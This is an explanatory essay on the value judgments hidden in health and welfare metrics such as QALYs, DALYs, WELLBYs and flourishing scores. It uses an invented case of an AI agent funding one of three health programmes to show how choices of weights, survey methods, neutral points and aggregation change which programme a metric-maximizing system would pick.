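# Value judgments inside welfare metrics that an AI might optimize

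## What QALYs and DALYs measure, and how an AI can be set to optimize them

Health economists most often measure what medical care and public health programmes achieve in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) or disability-adjusted life years (DALYs). Each unit combines length of life and state of health in one number, so a health ministry can compare a measles vaccine with a treatment for hepatitis. One QALY is a year of life in full health, while one DALY is a year of healthy life lost through early death or living with illness. A health service therefore tries to gain as many QALYs, or avert as many DALYs, as it can.

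Defining a QALY or a DALY requires decisions that medical data cannot settle: whose opinion of an illness counts, how long a life ought to last, and whether a year of health in 2060 matters as much as one today. Economists and philosophers have argued over these decisions for decades, mostly assuming that officials would consider the resulting figure and then use their own judgment. The decisions matter more when someone sets an AI system to maximize that figure.

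### The two formulas

To count QALYs, an analyst divides a life into stretches spent in different health states, multiplies the length of each stretch by a quality weight, and adds up the results:

QALYs = sum of (years in a health state × quality weight of that state)

The weight is 1 for full health and 0 for a state equivalent to being dead, and it can fall below 0 for states that people consider worse than being dead. Analysts take the weights from surveys of people's preferences. In *Ethical Issues in the Development of Summary Measures of Population Health Status*, the philosopher Dan Brock (1998) gives the example of ten years at a weight of 0.75, which make 7.5 QALYs. A treatment's benefit is the difference between a patient's QALYs with it and without it. If a patient would live four more years at 0.5 without an operation (2 QALYs) and ten years at 0.75 with it (7.5 QALYs), the operation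 adds 5.5 QALYs.

DALYs measure loss, and they have two parts:

DALYs = years of life lost + years lived with disability

To calculate years of life lost, analysts multiply the number of deaths at each age by the years of life that people of that age could still expect. To calculate years lived with disability, they multiply the number of people with a condition by the time they spend with it and by its disability weight, which runs from 0 (no health loss) to 1 (equivalent to death). If a disease in one year kills two people with 30 years ahead of them and leaves 100 others ill all year with a condition weighted 0.2, it causes 60 years of life lost and 20 years lived with disability, or 80 DALYs. *Burden of 375 diseases and injuries, risk-attributable burden of 88 risk factors* (Hay, Ong and colleagues, 2025) estimates a worldwide total of 2.80 billion DALYs in 2023, of which 1.81 billion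 were years of life lost and 990 million were years lived with disability.

*Quality-Adjusted and Disability-Adjusted Life Years (QALYs and DALYs)* (Turner, Chua and colleagues, 2026) advises against converting between quality weights and disability weights by subtracting from 1, unless the analyst warns the reader. Quality weights express preferences between health states, whereas today's disability weights come from people's answers to the narrower question of which of two persons is healthier. A Belgian comparison found that the relationship between the two kinds of weight is consistent in direction but not linear, whereas subtraction from 1 assumes a linear relationship. The two measures also count deaths differently. Analysts counting QALYs compare patients with what would have happened to them otherwise, while analysts counting DALYs compare each death with a reference lifespan.

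Multiplying years by a weight describes what people want for themselves only under some fairly demanding conditions, which Turner and colleagues set out. The weight of a health state must stay the same however long the state lasts. People must be willing to give up the same share of their remaining life for a cure, whether they have five years left or fifty. And they must be indifferent between one extra year for certain and a coin toss for two years or none. Researchers have tested that last condition most, because it is the easiest to test, and studies of such gambles consistently find that people are not indifferent. The DALY has no formal derivation like the one that spells out these conditions for the QALY.

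### Where they came from and who uses them

*Problematic cost–utility analysis of interventions for behavior problems in children and adolescents* traces the idea behind the QALY to a late-1960s paper on kidney failure by Klarman, Francis and Rosenthal. They counted the years of life that transplantation and dialysis each added, and estimated that a year of life with a transplant was 25% better than a year on dialysis, so eight years with a transplant were worth ten on dialysis.

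In Britain the attraction was budgetary. For *Quantifying life* (2018), the historians MacKillop and Sheard searched government archives and interviewed 44 people, mostly academics and civil servants. They found a handwritten health department memorandum from 1970 with the observation that "the more people we keep alive, the more it will cost the service". A year later three economists at the University of York, Tony Culyer, Bob Lavers and Alan Williams, sketched a measure of ill health that combined pain with restricted activity. Who first used the word QALY is still disputed. Researchers first proposed the QALY as the standard measure for cost-effectiveness studies in 1977, according to Turner and colleagues, and its use spread in the 1990s as governments began to assess new treatments systematically.

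Christopher Murray and his collaborators developed the DALY for a different purpose, to measure how much health the world's population was losing to each disease. The World Bank published the first results in its 1993 *World Development Report*. That work grew into the Global Burden of Disease study, which the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation at the University of Washington now leads.

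QALYs still dominate in rich countries and are spreading in middle-income ones. England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the National Health Service on what to fund, assesses new medicines by their cost per QALY gained, which it now compares with a range of £25,000 to £35,000. DALYs remain the usual unit in global health and in studies of poorer countries, which often lack local surveys of preferences.

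### Three programmes

The rest of the discussion uses an invented example. An AI agent, a system that chooses and carries out actions itself, has the money to fund one of three health programmes. Programme A prevents 10 deaths at age 5. Programme B prevents 24 deaths at age 60. Programme C prevents no deaths, but raises the quality weight of 1,000 people by 0.16 for five years. Everyone saved by A or B lives in full health until age 80.

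| Programme | Calculation | QALYs gained | Deaths prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 people × 75 years × 1 | 750 | 10 |
| B | 24 people × 20 years × 1 | 480 | 24 |
| C | 1,000 people × 5 years × 0.16 | 800 | 0 |

Ranking the programmes by QALYs puts C first and B last, and ranking them by deaths prevented reverses the order, even though the programmes and the facts about them are the same. The three scores in DALYs averted would match those in the QALY column if the analyst set the reference lifespan at 80 and C lowered its participants' disability weight by 0.16.

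The assumption of full health until 80 is generous. Turner and colleagues cite an English study in which men had a life expectancy at birth of 79.67 years, but only 68.21 years after adjusting for the average quality of life at each age. A and B would both score lower with weights like those. C would still score 800, because its score is already based on the difference between two weights.

### Estimates of fact and judgments of value

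Some of the numbers in the example are factual estimates, such as how many five-year-olds will die without programme A. Better data would settle a disagreement about that number. But people could agree on all the evidence and still disagree about a value judgment, such as whether 24 deaths at 60 are worse than 10 deaths at 5.

Brock finds that any QALY or DALY requires both an empirical description of people's condition before and after a treatment and a value judgment about how much worse one condition is than another. Brock criticized the DALY's designers for asking health professionals to make that judgment, since their training gives them no special authority over it.

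Many inputs mix facts with value judgments, and life expectancy is an example. In *Value choices in summary measures of population health* (2017), the philosopher Andrew Schroeder revisits a comparison Murray used to explain the DALY. Two women die at 40, one in Kigali and one in Paris. How long each would otherwise have lived is a factual question, and on the mortality figures of the time the woman in Kigali had fewer years ahead of her, so an analyst using those figures would record her death as the smaller loss. Murray thought that unfair, because it would count a death for less when the victim lived in a place where people die early of other causes. The DALY therefore assigns the same remaining years to every death at a given age (early versions still separated men and women). Demographers supplied the numbers in the resulting table, but Murray chose a single table for the whole world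 on egalitarian grounds.

By Schroeder's test, a measure is value-laden if its makers adopted it, or gave it a particular structure, because of their values. He imagines two economists who both discount the future benefits of a vaccine by 3% a year. Alice does so because research suggests a 3% chance each year that a cheap cure will make the vaccine unnecessary. Ellen does so because she believes that people owe more to their contemporaries than to later generations. Their spreadsheets are identical, but only Ellen has made a value judgment. Someone inspecting an AI system's objective therefore couldn't tell from its settings alone whether a discount rate like this one reflects a prediction or a value judgment.

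By this test, Schroeder argues, values go much deeper into these measures than their users generally admit. The literature usually names three value choices (extra weight for some ages, the discounting of future years, and the weights for health states) and occasionally adds life expectancy. He counts at least eight in the various editions of the Global Burden of Disease study, some of which look like pure technique:

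- Someone may have two conditions at once, each with a disability weight of 0.2. The 2010 edition combined such weights by multiplication, which gives 0.36. In the 1990 edition Murray had added them, which gives 0.4, on the ground that a new disability should not count for less because it strikes a person who already has one.
- A study can assign disability to the year in which people live with it or to the year in which it began. The 1990 edition did the latter, to bring out current trends in disease. The 2010 edition switched, partly so that people who need services now would not drop out of the count.
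- Rankings of the leading causes of ill health depend on how finely the authors divide the causes. With cancers split by site, the highest-placed one, lung cancer, came 22nd. As a single group, cancers would have come first.

The evidence is stronger for some of the eight value choices than for others. For life expectancy and for combined conditions, Schroeder can quote Murray explicitly giving a moral reason. For the grouping of causes, he has only a remark about looking for "programmatic or public health significance". He concludes that a value choice was highly likely, and the remark supports no stronger conclusion. The study has also left age weights and discounting out of its main results since 2010. But Schroeder's test is deliberately strict. It excludes values that a researcher copied from a textbook without noticing, so a looser test would lengthen the list. He made his argument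 about DALYs, but most of the choices have a counterpart in QALYs.

### From a measure to an objective

An objective is whatever an AI system is set to maximize or minimize. In reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and feedback, it takes the form of a reward: a single number that the agent receives after each action. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in whatever situation it meets. *RLHF* (2025), a survey of training methods that use human feedback, gives the standard formula for the value of a policy π:

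J(π) = E [ Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]

Here r is the reward for taking action a in situation s at time t. The sum runs over all times, and E is the average over everything that might happen. The factor γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1, makes later rewards count less than earlier ones. Training searches for the policy with the highest total, or as close to it as the method can get. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this search as the agent's whole task, and *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) concludes that the reward's design directly determines which policy the agent learns.

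The running example has one decision with three possible actions. The best policy is to fund C if the reward is QALYs gained, or B if it is deaths prevented. Because the formula averages over outcomes, a gamble with an even chance of saving 20 five-year-olds or none would earn the same expected reward as programme A, which saves 10 for certain. People in the survival studies did not show this indifference to risk.

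A committee uses the same number differently. Under NICE's manual (2026), committees start by giving every QALY equal weight, but they may depart from that, for instance when patients are severely ill, and may consider benefits that the QALY leaves out. They also consider how plausible the economic model is and what would happen if they decided wrongly. They can consult on draft recommendations, and they must explain their reasoning publicly. A poor QALY estimate can still mislead a committee, but these steps give it several chances to notice the error.

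Brock gives the example of a widely used index that assigns a weight of 0.95 to needing glasses or a hearing aid. Sparing 20 people that need for a year therefore gains 1 QALY, the same as keeping one person alive for a year in full health. Brock doubts that the people who supplied the weights intended this trade, and reports that they reject such trades when asked about them openly. A committee member who saw that result would question it, but an agent rewarded only for QALYs would have no reason to prefer saving the life, and would choose to spare people the need for glasses if it could reach 21 of them.

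The literature divides on whether that fault lies with the QALY or with its user. Turner and colleagues list the equal value of all QALYs among the assumptions commonly associated with the framework. Schroeder attributes the assumption to how the measure is used. Someone who measures the floor area of several apartments has not claimed that a square foot of closet is worth a square foot of kitchen, but someone who chooses an apartment solely because it has the largest area has acted as if it were. The disagreement makes little practical difference to the designer of an AI system, because a system that maximizes total QALYs treats them all as equally valuable. Brock would add that maximizing the total commits the designer to a utilitarian view of justice, in which the size of the total matters and who receives the benefit does not.

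An agent that maximizes QALYs also treats a narrow lead the same as a wide one. Programme C leads A by 50 QALYs, and the whole lead depends on a survey-based weight. If the improvement in C had been 0.15 instead of 0.16, the two programmes would tie at 750. At 0.14, the agent would fund A.

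## Choosing what the metric counts as welfare

Programme C improves 1,000 people's lives for five years, but evaluators must decide what kind of improvement to count before they can measure it. They might count better health, or something that better health brings, such as greater satisfaction with life. Philosophers have long disagreed about what makes a life go well for the person living it. Under preference theories, a life goes better when the person gets what they want. Under experience theories, it goes better when it feels better. Under objective-list theories, some things, such as friendship and knowledge, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them.

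### Four things a metric could count

The simplest choice is to count only health, which means picking one item from an objective list. Economists call this extra-welfarism, and Turner and colleagues report that it typically underlies the use of QALYs. The best reason for it is practical, because a health ministry knows how to produce health and other ministries look after schools and housing. But people want more from life than health, and an agent that counted only health would give up any amount of income, companionship or freedom for a small health gain.

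A designer could instead count what health is worth to the person, measured by the sacrifices people say they would make for it. The QALY's weights already do this, so in practice the QALY treats health as the goal and uses preferences to value it. Preferences let the public, rather than officials, decide whether pain is worse than immobility. But they are an unreliable guide to people's own good. Hausman (2012), in *Health, well-being, and measuring the burden of disease*, gives the example of a young man too ill to join the army when an enemy invades. He may be better off for his illness, even though he was deeply committed to fighting.

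People who want to measure well-being directly usually choose life satisfaction. It is closest to the experience theories, although people who rate their lives are judging them as well as reporting a feeling. A single question covers illness, debt and loneliness, so an agent could compare a hip operation with a housing grant. The most serious objection is that people adapt. If someone who has lost the use of their legs eventually feels as satisfied as before, the metric shows no benefit from a cure.

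A metric can also score several goods separately. The capability approach, for example, looks at people's freedom to do and be what they have reason to value. With separate scores, a loss of friendship stays visible even when income rises. But someone has to choose which goods to list, and the metric will also score the lives of people who disagree with that choice.

### What EQ-5D leaves out

By far the most common source of QALY weights is EQ-5D, a questionnaire on mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. A formula called a value set turns each combination of answers into a quality weight. None of the five questions concerns dignity, relationships, fatigue or hearing, so these affect the weight only if they change one of the five answers, as when fatigue keeps someone from work. *Criteria for developing, assessing and selecting candidate EQ-5D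 bolt-ons* cites research that found weaknesses in EQ-5D when it is used for severe mental illness.

Many people with problems therefore score as perfectly healthy on the five standard EQ-5D-5L questions. *Comparative performance of EQ-5D-5L bolt-ons in China and the Netherlands* (Cho, Janssen and colleagues, 2026) analysed a survey of 9,025 adults. On the standard questions, 45% of the Chinese and 32% of the Dutch respondents reported no problems. Adding a question about vision cut those shares to 30% and 22%. Adding seven more questions, on hearing, breathing, sleep, tiredness, relationships, self-confidence and memory or cognition, cut them to 23% and 11%.

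After a questionnaire detects a problem, someone must still judge how much it matters. Yang, Rowen and colleagues (2015), in *An Exploratory Study to Test the Impact on Three “Bolt-On” Items*, asked 300 members of the British public to value health states with and without an extra question. A state with moderate pain and no other problem had a weight of 0.94. The weight fell to 0.85 with the worst level of hearing problems, 0.82 with the worst tiredness and 0.69 with the worst vision. Suppose programme C cured severe sight problems in 1,000 people whose only other complaint was moderate pain. If their poor sight had not altered their answers to the five standard questions, an analyst using only those questions would record no gain. With the vision question added, the gain would be 0.25 per person per year, or 1,250 QALYs over five years, compared with programme A's 750.

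A designer cannot just add a fixed penalty for deafness to the existing formula, because the effect depends on the person's other health problems. In the most severe state that Yang and colleagues tested, none of the extra problems lowered the weight by a statistically significant amount. In a moderate state, telling respondents that the person's hearing was fine raised the weight from 0.71 to 0.80. *Measurement properties of the EQ-5D in populations* points out that economists would need new valuation surveys before they could use the extra answers in a QALY. The questions in the Chinese and Dutch survey have no value sets yet.

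According to *Health and happiness research topics*, a series of forum posts on measuring well-being, EQ-5D explains only about 25% of the variation in people's subjective well-being, the lowest share of six instruments in one comparison. AQoL-8D, a broader questionnaire that researchers use in Australia, explains 40–60%, partly because it includes questions about happiness. It has 35 questions and takes about five minutes to complete, compared with one minute for EQ-5D.

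The designer must also decide whose welfare to count. NICE's *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026) cites a review of its decisions up to 2022, in which only 25 technology appraisals, 4% of the total, included carers' quality of life. Among evaluations of highly specialised treatments, which are usually for childhood diseases, the figure was 11, or 65%. Effects on families can be large enough to change a ranking. If each death that programme A prevents would have lowered two parents' quality weights by 0.1 for 30 years, counting the parents adds 60 QALYs, and A overtakes C by 810 to 800. (C's participants may have carers too, and counting them could reverse the order again.)

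The five-level EQ-5D and its value set are also for adults only, and NICE recommends no particular measure for anyone under 18. Each child saved by programme A will live 13 years before turning 18, so 130 of the programme's 750 QALYs depend on weights for which England has no recommended questionnaire.

### Whether DALYs should measure health or well-being

In the original study, as Turner and colleagues recount, the makers of the DALY defined the burden of a disease as a loss of well-being. Since the 2010 edition, they have defined it only as a departure from "optimal health". A blind person may be in good health otherwise, so people judging only who is healthier may treat blindness as a small loss, however much it affects the person's life. Critics have attacked the disability weight for blindness as too low. The 2010 surveys found that people in very different countries gave similar answers,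 which seemed to show that a single set of weights could serve the whole world. Critics reply that people agreed because the question was so narrow.

Hausman argues that nobody can measure an amount of health. Neither a deaf person nor someone with a bad knee has more health than the other, just as a basket of four apples and one loaf is neither larger nor smaller than a basket of one apple and three loaves. One state contains more health than another only if it is at least as good in every respect. *What makes a health system good?* similarly says it is a substantive assumption that influenza, depression and spina bifida all reduce one common thing. People can still judge which state is better or worse, and Hausman concludes that any single number for health has to express such a judgment. Asking who is "healthier" therefore doesn't remove values from the DALY.

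If the number expresses a value anyway, one option is to measure well-being itself. The philosopher John Broome argues for this because the harm a condition does depends on circumstances. Asthma is less bad for people in good housing, and blindness is less bad for people with internet access, so neither condition has one fixed value. Hausman replies that health matters for reasons besides well-being, such as the opportunities it gives people. For example, paraplegia remains a significant disability even for someone who has adapted to it and lives an excellent life. Hausman also doubts that health economists could do what Broome asks, since predicting a disease's effect on well-being means predicting economic growth, education and political stability too. A good enough forecasting system might weaken that last objection, but it wouldn't affect the others.

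Hausman accepts that Broome's point about circumstances is a serious problem for any fixed weight. One remedy is to average a condition's value over the circumstances in which people have it:

V(h) = Σ fᵢ vᵢ(h)

Here vᵢ(h) is the value of health state h in circumstance i, and fᵢ is the share of cases in that circumstance. If blindness had a value of 0.8 for the 30% of blind people with good support and 0.4 for the other 70%, the average would be 0.52. Hausman concedes that collecting all these values is not feasible. The average would also be wrong for both groups, and an agent that used it to decide where to send money would overlook that blindness does more harm where support is poor.

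### Counting life satisfaction: the WELLBY

The wellbeing-adjusted life year, or WELLBY, is meant to do for life satisfaction what the QALY does for health. One WELLBY is one point of life satisfaction for one person for one year. The points come from a survey question that Britain's statistics office uses: how satisfied are you with your life nowadays, from 0 (not at all) to 10 (completely)?

An analyst who wants to compare saving lives with improving them also needs a neutral point, the score at which being alive is worth no more than being dead. A year at 7.5 counts as 7.5 WELLBYs if the neutral point is 0, but as 5.5 if it is 2. Suppose that everyone saved by A or B would rate their life at 7.5, close to the British average, and that C raises its participants' ratings by one point.

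| Programme | WELLBYs, neutral point 0 | WELLBYs, neutral point 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 750 years × 7.5 = 5,625 | 750 years × 5.5 = 4,125 |
| B | 480 years × 7.5 = 3,600 | 480 years × 5.5 = 2,640 |
| C | 5,000 years × 1 = 5,000 | 5,000 years × 1 = 5,000 |

A ranks first if the neutral point is 0, and C ranks first if it is 2, with the lead changing at about 0.8. Adaptation could affect the ranking even more. If C's participants had grown used to their condition, so that treatment raised their ratings by only 0.2, C would score 1,000 and rank last in both columns.

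There is little evidence about where the neutral point lies. In *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment*, Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues (2025) mention an earlier feasibility study whose participants rated death at about 2 out of 10. Their own participants were very reluctant to risk death even from a life rated 2. This reluctance suggests either a lower neutral point or a fear of death that the scale does not capture.

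People probably also differ in how they use the scale. One person's 5 may be another's 7, and someone's standard may shift after an illness. Researchers can partly correct for this with vignettes, short descriptions of imaginary lives that everyone rates. Cooper and colleagues asked 300 people in the UK to rate five vignettes, ranging from someone who loves their job, family and sport to someone who is too ill to work and always lonely. The median ratings were 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2.

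Adding up WELLBYs assumes that a point is worth the same everywhere on the scale, and the same study tested this assumption. Participants chose between a certain outcome, such as the life rated 6, and a gamble between the lives rated 8 and 4. The chance of the worse life started at 50% and fell in steps, to as low as one in a million, until the participant accepted the gamble. When choosing for themselves, the median participant treated the fall from 6 to 4 as 2.2 times as bad as the rise from 6 to 8 was good. When participants chose a policy for a whole society, the ratio was 6.1. Both figures are rough because each is based on a midpoint between two of the chances offered.

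From these choices Cooper and colleagues calculated what level of life satisfaction, if everyone had it, would be as good as Britain's actual distribution. It was between 5.69 and 6.99, compared with an actual mean of 7.45. The result depended on whether they used choices about personal risk or about society, and mean or median preferences. But people tend to overweight tiny probabilities, and adjusting for this reduced the gap from 0.46–1.76 points to 0.30–0.74. A more extreme adjustment left at most 0.36. The study is therefore better evidence that the average is too high than of the size of the error. An agent that maximized average life satisfaction would treat moving one person from 8 to 10 and another from 4 to 2 as neutral, though most participants would reject that trade. Cooper and colleagues advise against letting any system that needs such figures operate without human supervision.

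### Flourishing as a success criterion for AI

A steady life satisfaction score can also hide the loss of something in particular. Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026), in *Optimising for Flourishing*, make this objection to the WELLBY and propose judging AI systems by six kinds of well-being: physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary. They combine the six in a flourishing score F, using weights that add up to 1, and suggest that AI systems maximize

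R = αΠ + βF

where Π is what a system might otherwise pursue, such as profit or engagement, and α and β set the importance of each part.

A weighted sum allows a large enough gain in profit to make up for any loss of flourishing, and a gain in financial well-being to make up for lost friendships. To guard against this, Ruan and colleagues add conditions for approving an AI system. Flourishing must rise overall, no kind of well-being may fall below an agreed minimum, and no group may suffer an unacceptable loss. The result must also hold under other reasonable weights, and no feasible alternative may do better. They imagine a company where AI raises output by 15% and cuts errors by 12%, while staff lose autonomy, security and meaning in their work. Under these conditions, the company would have to redesign the system before expanding it.

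These conditions protect people better than the formula does, but they are not part of R, so an agent trained on R alone could make the trades they forbid. Some of the indicators are ambiguous. Ruan and colleagues suggest divorce rates as one sign of relational well-being, but a divorce may end a miserable marriage. They acknowledge that heavier use of support services can mean either that people are worse off or that help has become easier to get. The six kinds of well-being also overlap, so a weighted sum may count one improvement twice.

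In *Positive AI*, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2024) support well-being as an objective for AI but warn that it changes slowly, whereas AI systems adjust quickly. Ruan and colleagues would address this mismatch with indicators that organizations can track in real time, which brings back the risk that a system improves the indicator without improving anyone's life.

Nobody has calibrated the proposal's weights or run a field trial, and according to the paper, the proposal is not ready to be used on its own as a reward function. It is more useful as a checklist for people reviewing an AI system, who can see which kind of well-being has suffered and ask whether the gains elsewhere justify the loss.

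## Turning states of health into numbers

Programme C beats programme A only because its participants' quality weight rises by 0.16, and nobody can observe that number directly. Researchers obtain such weights by asking people to compare a state of health with something else, such as a shorter life, a risk of death or the health of strangers. They have no independent measurement to check the answers against. Brouwer, in *The EQ-5D-5L valuation set for England*, advised NICE that the preferences a survey reveals arguably depend on both what people want and how they are asked.

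### Five ways to ask

The usual method for EQ-5D is the time trade-off. An interviewer describes a health state and asks whether the respondent would rather live in it for ten years and then die, or live for a shorter time in full health. The interviewer varies the shorter time until the respondent finds the two lives equally good. If that happens at seven years, the state's weight is 7 ÷ 10 = 0.7.

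That division is correct only if the respondent cares about every year equally. People who care less about distant years give up the last three of their ten quite readily. If they discount the future by 3% a year, the same answer implies a weight of about 0.73, so 0.7 is too low. Respondents who strongly dislike losing years give up fewer of them, which makes the weight too high. Brouwer lists both as known biases that the standard calculation ignores.

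In a standard gamble, the respondent chooses between staying in the health state for certain and taking a treatment that either restores full health or kills them immediately. Suppose the two options seem equally good when the chance of success is 80%. The weight is then 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8. This calculation is valid only if people weigh outcomes strictly by their probabilities. A cautious person demands a high chance of success before risking death, and the analyst will misread that caution as a sign that the health state isn't so bad. Turner and colleagues describe a persistent gap between standard gamble and time trade-off values, and mention attitudes to risk as one proposed explanation.

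A gap like this could change which programme the agent funds in the running example. Suppose time trade-offs value the health of C's participants at 0.70 before the programme and 0.86 after it, while standard gambles value the same two states at 0.80 and 0.91. Using the standard gamble values reduces the gain from 0.16 to 0.11 and C's score from 800 QALYs to 550, so the agent funds A instead.

A rating scale (or visual analogue scale) is much quicker. The respondent marks the state on a line from 0 for dead to 100 for full health, and a mark at 60 gives a weight of 0.6. The respondent doesn't have to consider risk, lost years or other people. But they also give up nothing, so the analyst has to assume that the respondent values the step from 60 to 70 as much as the step from 20 to 30. Turner and colleagues report that some economists have criticized rating scales for biases and inconsistent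 scores.

In a person trade-off, respondents judge benefits to other people. They say how many patients a programme would have to cure of a condition, for a year, to do as much good as keeping ten healthy people alive for that year. If the answer is 40, the condition takes away 10 ÷ 40 = 0.25 of a healthy year, and its quality weight is 0.75. Brock thinks such questions are the right ones for allocating resources between patients, because respondents can take fairness into account. The Norwegian researcher Erik Nord, who developed the method, found that people cared more about how ill patients were at the start than about how much they would improve.

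This is also a drawback for the designer of an objective, because the resulting number combines how bad a condition is with who ought to have priority. A designer who then adds a separate bonus for severely ill patients may count the same concern twice. The two kinds of question can also give quite different weights. *Social evaluation of health care versus personal evaluation of health status*, which drew on Norwegian and Australian surveys, concluded that the EuroQol instrument, an early form of EQ-5D, set its weights too low by the standard of person trade-offs. Higher weights for states of illness leave less to gain from improving health, so they favour saving lives over programmes like C.

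In a paired comparison, respondents say which of two people is healthier, but not by how much. Analysts infer the size of the difference from how often respondents agree, commonly using a probit model, which converts percentages into distances along a bell curve. If 69% of respondents call the first person healthier, the model puts the two states about half a unit apart, and if 84% do, it puts them one unit apart. Using agreement to measure differences in severity can mislead. Nearly everyone would agree that a sore knee with a mild headache is worse than a sore knee alone, so the model would put the two states far apart even though the difference is trivial.

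The resulting scale also has no fixed ends, because nobody has compared any of the states with death. Health economists use similar choices, called discrete choice experiments, for EQ-5D, and have had to combine them with time trade-off answers to place the states between dead and full health. Brouwer considers the combination innovative but thinks it is unclear whether it reflects people's preferences better than either method alone.

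### Whose answers count

Researchers can put any of these questions to patients, clinicians or the general public. Haagsma, Polinder and colleagues (2014), in *Review of disability weight studies*, compared 22 studies that produced weights for the DALY. They cite research in which patients judged their own disease less bad than the public did, though other researchers dispute the finding. Clinicians and the public also differ, but neither group consistently gives higher weights. In Burkina Faso, the public gave paraplegia a disability weight of 0.42 and health professionals gave it 0.55, but the public rated diabetes higher than the professionals did, at 0.49 against 0.34. In Zimbabwe, the two groups' rankings of 22 conditions had a correlation of only 0.32.

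In 1996, the makers of the DALY chose to ask clinicians because they have seen many conditions and can compare them. But when clinicians judge a condition, they may unwittingly count the other illnesses that usually accompany it, as Salomon, Vos and colleagues point out in *Common values in assessing health outcomes from disease and injury* (2012). Patients know their own condition best but may know little about the others they must compare it with. Members of the public have to imagine most of the states. The democratic argument for asking them is that the weights inform public policy, so the public's values should shape them.

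Many agencies divide the work: patients describe their own health on EQ-5D, and a survey of the public supplies the value set.

The adaptation that complicates life satisfaction scores also explains much of the difference between patients' answers and the public's. Brock argues that some gap would remain even if the public had better descriptions of disability. People without a disability consider how badly it would disrupt their current plans, while people who have lived with it for years have usually made other plans that it disrupts less. Both groups can be right about their own lives, so better information would not determine whose answers to use.

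Brock also warns that people can adapt to injustice. Women in a society that has long discriminated against them may not express dissatisfaction with the poor health that results, so a metric based on their satisfaction would make the injustice look less serious.

Using patients' weights can both help and harm people with a disability. Suppose the public gives a condition a quality weight of 0.5 and the people who have it give it 0.8. With the public's weight, curing someone for a year and keeping someone with the condition alive for a year each gain 0.5 QALYs. With the patients' weight, the cure gains only 0.2 QALYs and the extra year of life gains 0.8. An agent using the patients' weight would therefore spend less on cures and more on keeping people with the condition alive.

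A designer who chooses to use the public's preferences still has to deal with disagreement among the public. In *Exploring health preference heterogeneity in the UK*, Schneider, Devlin and colleagues (2024) calculated a separate value set for each of 874 respondents to an online survey. The respondents rated the levels of severity, compared the importance of the five EQ-5D questions and identified the point at which a state is as bad as being dead. The personal value sets predicted 78% of their choices in three further comparisons. Preferences varied greatly between respondents, and demographic characteristics explained little of the variation. A sample that matches the country's demographics may therefore still misrepresent its preferences.

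### States worse than dead

Some respondents would rather die at once than spend ten years in a severe state. The ordinary time trade-off cannot express this, because its lowest answer is zero healthy years, which gives a weight of 0. Interviewers therefore add a lead time of ten healthy years before the illness starts. The respondent compares ten healthy years followed by ten years in the severe state with a shorter life in full health. If four healthy years seem just as good, then

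10 + 10w = 4, so w = −0.6

The lowest possible answer is still zero healthy years, but it now gives a weight of −1. The length of the lead time sets that limit, so with twenty healthy years at the start, answers could give weights as low as −2. Brouwer counts this design among the normative choices in England's first EQ-5D-5L survey, and notes that answers in the older three-level survey could give weights below −1.

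Schneider and colleagues avoided lead times. They asked people to compare the worst EQ-5D state with being dead. If a respondent preferred being dead, a computer searched for another state that they considered about as bad as death. In the paper's worked example, that state is 74% of the way down from full health to the worst state. Giving that state a weight of 0, and full health a weight of 1, puts the worst state at 1 − 1/0.74, or about −0.35. The method allows weights below −1, so a person who placed death a quarter of the way down would give the worst state a weight of −3.

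The lowest possible answer in the lead-time survey is −1, so a respondent who gives it may think the state is even worse. Many analysts use the Tobit model to estimate how far the true values extend below −1. The model assumes that people's true values for a state follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with the same spread for every state. Analysts fit the curve to the answers above −1 and the share of respondents at −1, then take the mean of the whole curve, including the part below −1.

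Suppose a quarter of respondents answer −1, and the best-fitting curve has a mean of −0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.60. The recorded answers average about −0.51, but the Tobit estimate is −0.60. Restoring someone from this state to full health for a year then gains 1.60 QALYs instead of 1.51. The extra 0.09 comes from the part of the curve below −1, where there are no recorded answers.

Manski and Mullahy (2026), in *Utilitarian or Quantile-Welfare Evaluation of Social Welfare?*, set out three objections to this practice. The estimates are fragile, because they change if the true values don't follow a normal distribution. People may have no settled opinion about states so far from their experience. And even if they hold extremely negative values, society may not want those values to have so much influence on policy. Some versions of the model also treat 1 as a limit on what people could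 express, which is odd because it implies that some states might be better than full health. Still, Manski and Mullahy call it defensible to treat the lower limit as a cut-off, since another survey method might have produced lower answers. Averaging the recorded answers is also a choice, because it treats everyone at the limit as meaning exactly −1.

The dispute continues, since researchers committed in advance to using versions of the Tobit model for the UK's 2026 value set. Some critics also object on moral grounds to any weight below zero, because it makes keeping a person alive count as a loss.

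### The mean or a quantile

To combine many people's valuations into one, analysts nearly always take the mean. Manski and Mullahy propose using a quantile instead, which is the value that a chosen share of people are at or below. The median is the 0.5 quantile, with half the people on each side. In this invented example, five people value two health states, X and Y.

| Person | State X | State Y |
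|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.8 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Mean | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| Median | 0.5 | 0.4 |

X is the worse state by the mean, but Y is worse by the median. An agent that could cure the same number of people of either would choose X if it used the mean and Y if it used the median. This difference depends on the value person 1 gave X. If that value had been −0.1, the mean for X would have been 0.36 and Y would have been worse by both measures.

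Manski and Mullahy first argue that a quantile requires less information about people's preferences than a mean does; extreme answers are not their main concern. To take a mean, an analyst must assume that a rise from 0.2 to 0.4 is worth as much as a rise from 0.6 to 0.8, and that such differences are comparable between people. To take a median, the analyst only needs to know how many people would prefer seven healthy years to ten years in the state, how many would prefer six, and so on. The analyst must still treat a given number of healthy years as worth the same to everyone.

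The choice of quantile also reflects an attitude to inequality. A planner who uses a lower quantile gives more weight to people who are badly off, and at the extreme considers only the worst-off person, as in the philosopher John Rawls's theory of justice. In the table, the 0.25 quantile is the second-lowest value in each column, which is 0.1 for X and 0.2 for Y, so X is again the worse state. This argument for a lower quantile is weaker when the planner has only a value set, because imagining a terrible state doesn't make someone badly off. Person 1 dreads state X but may never be in it.

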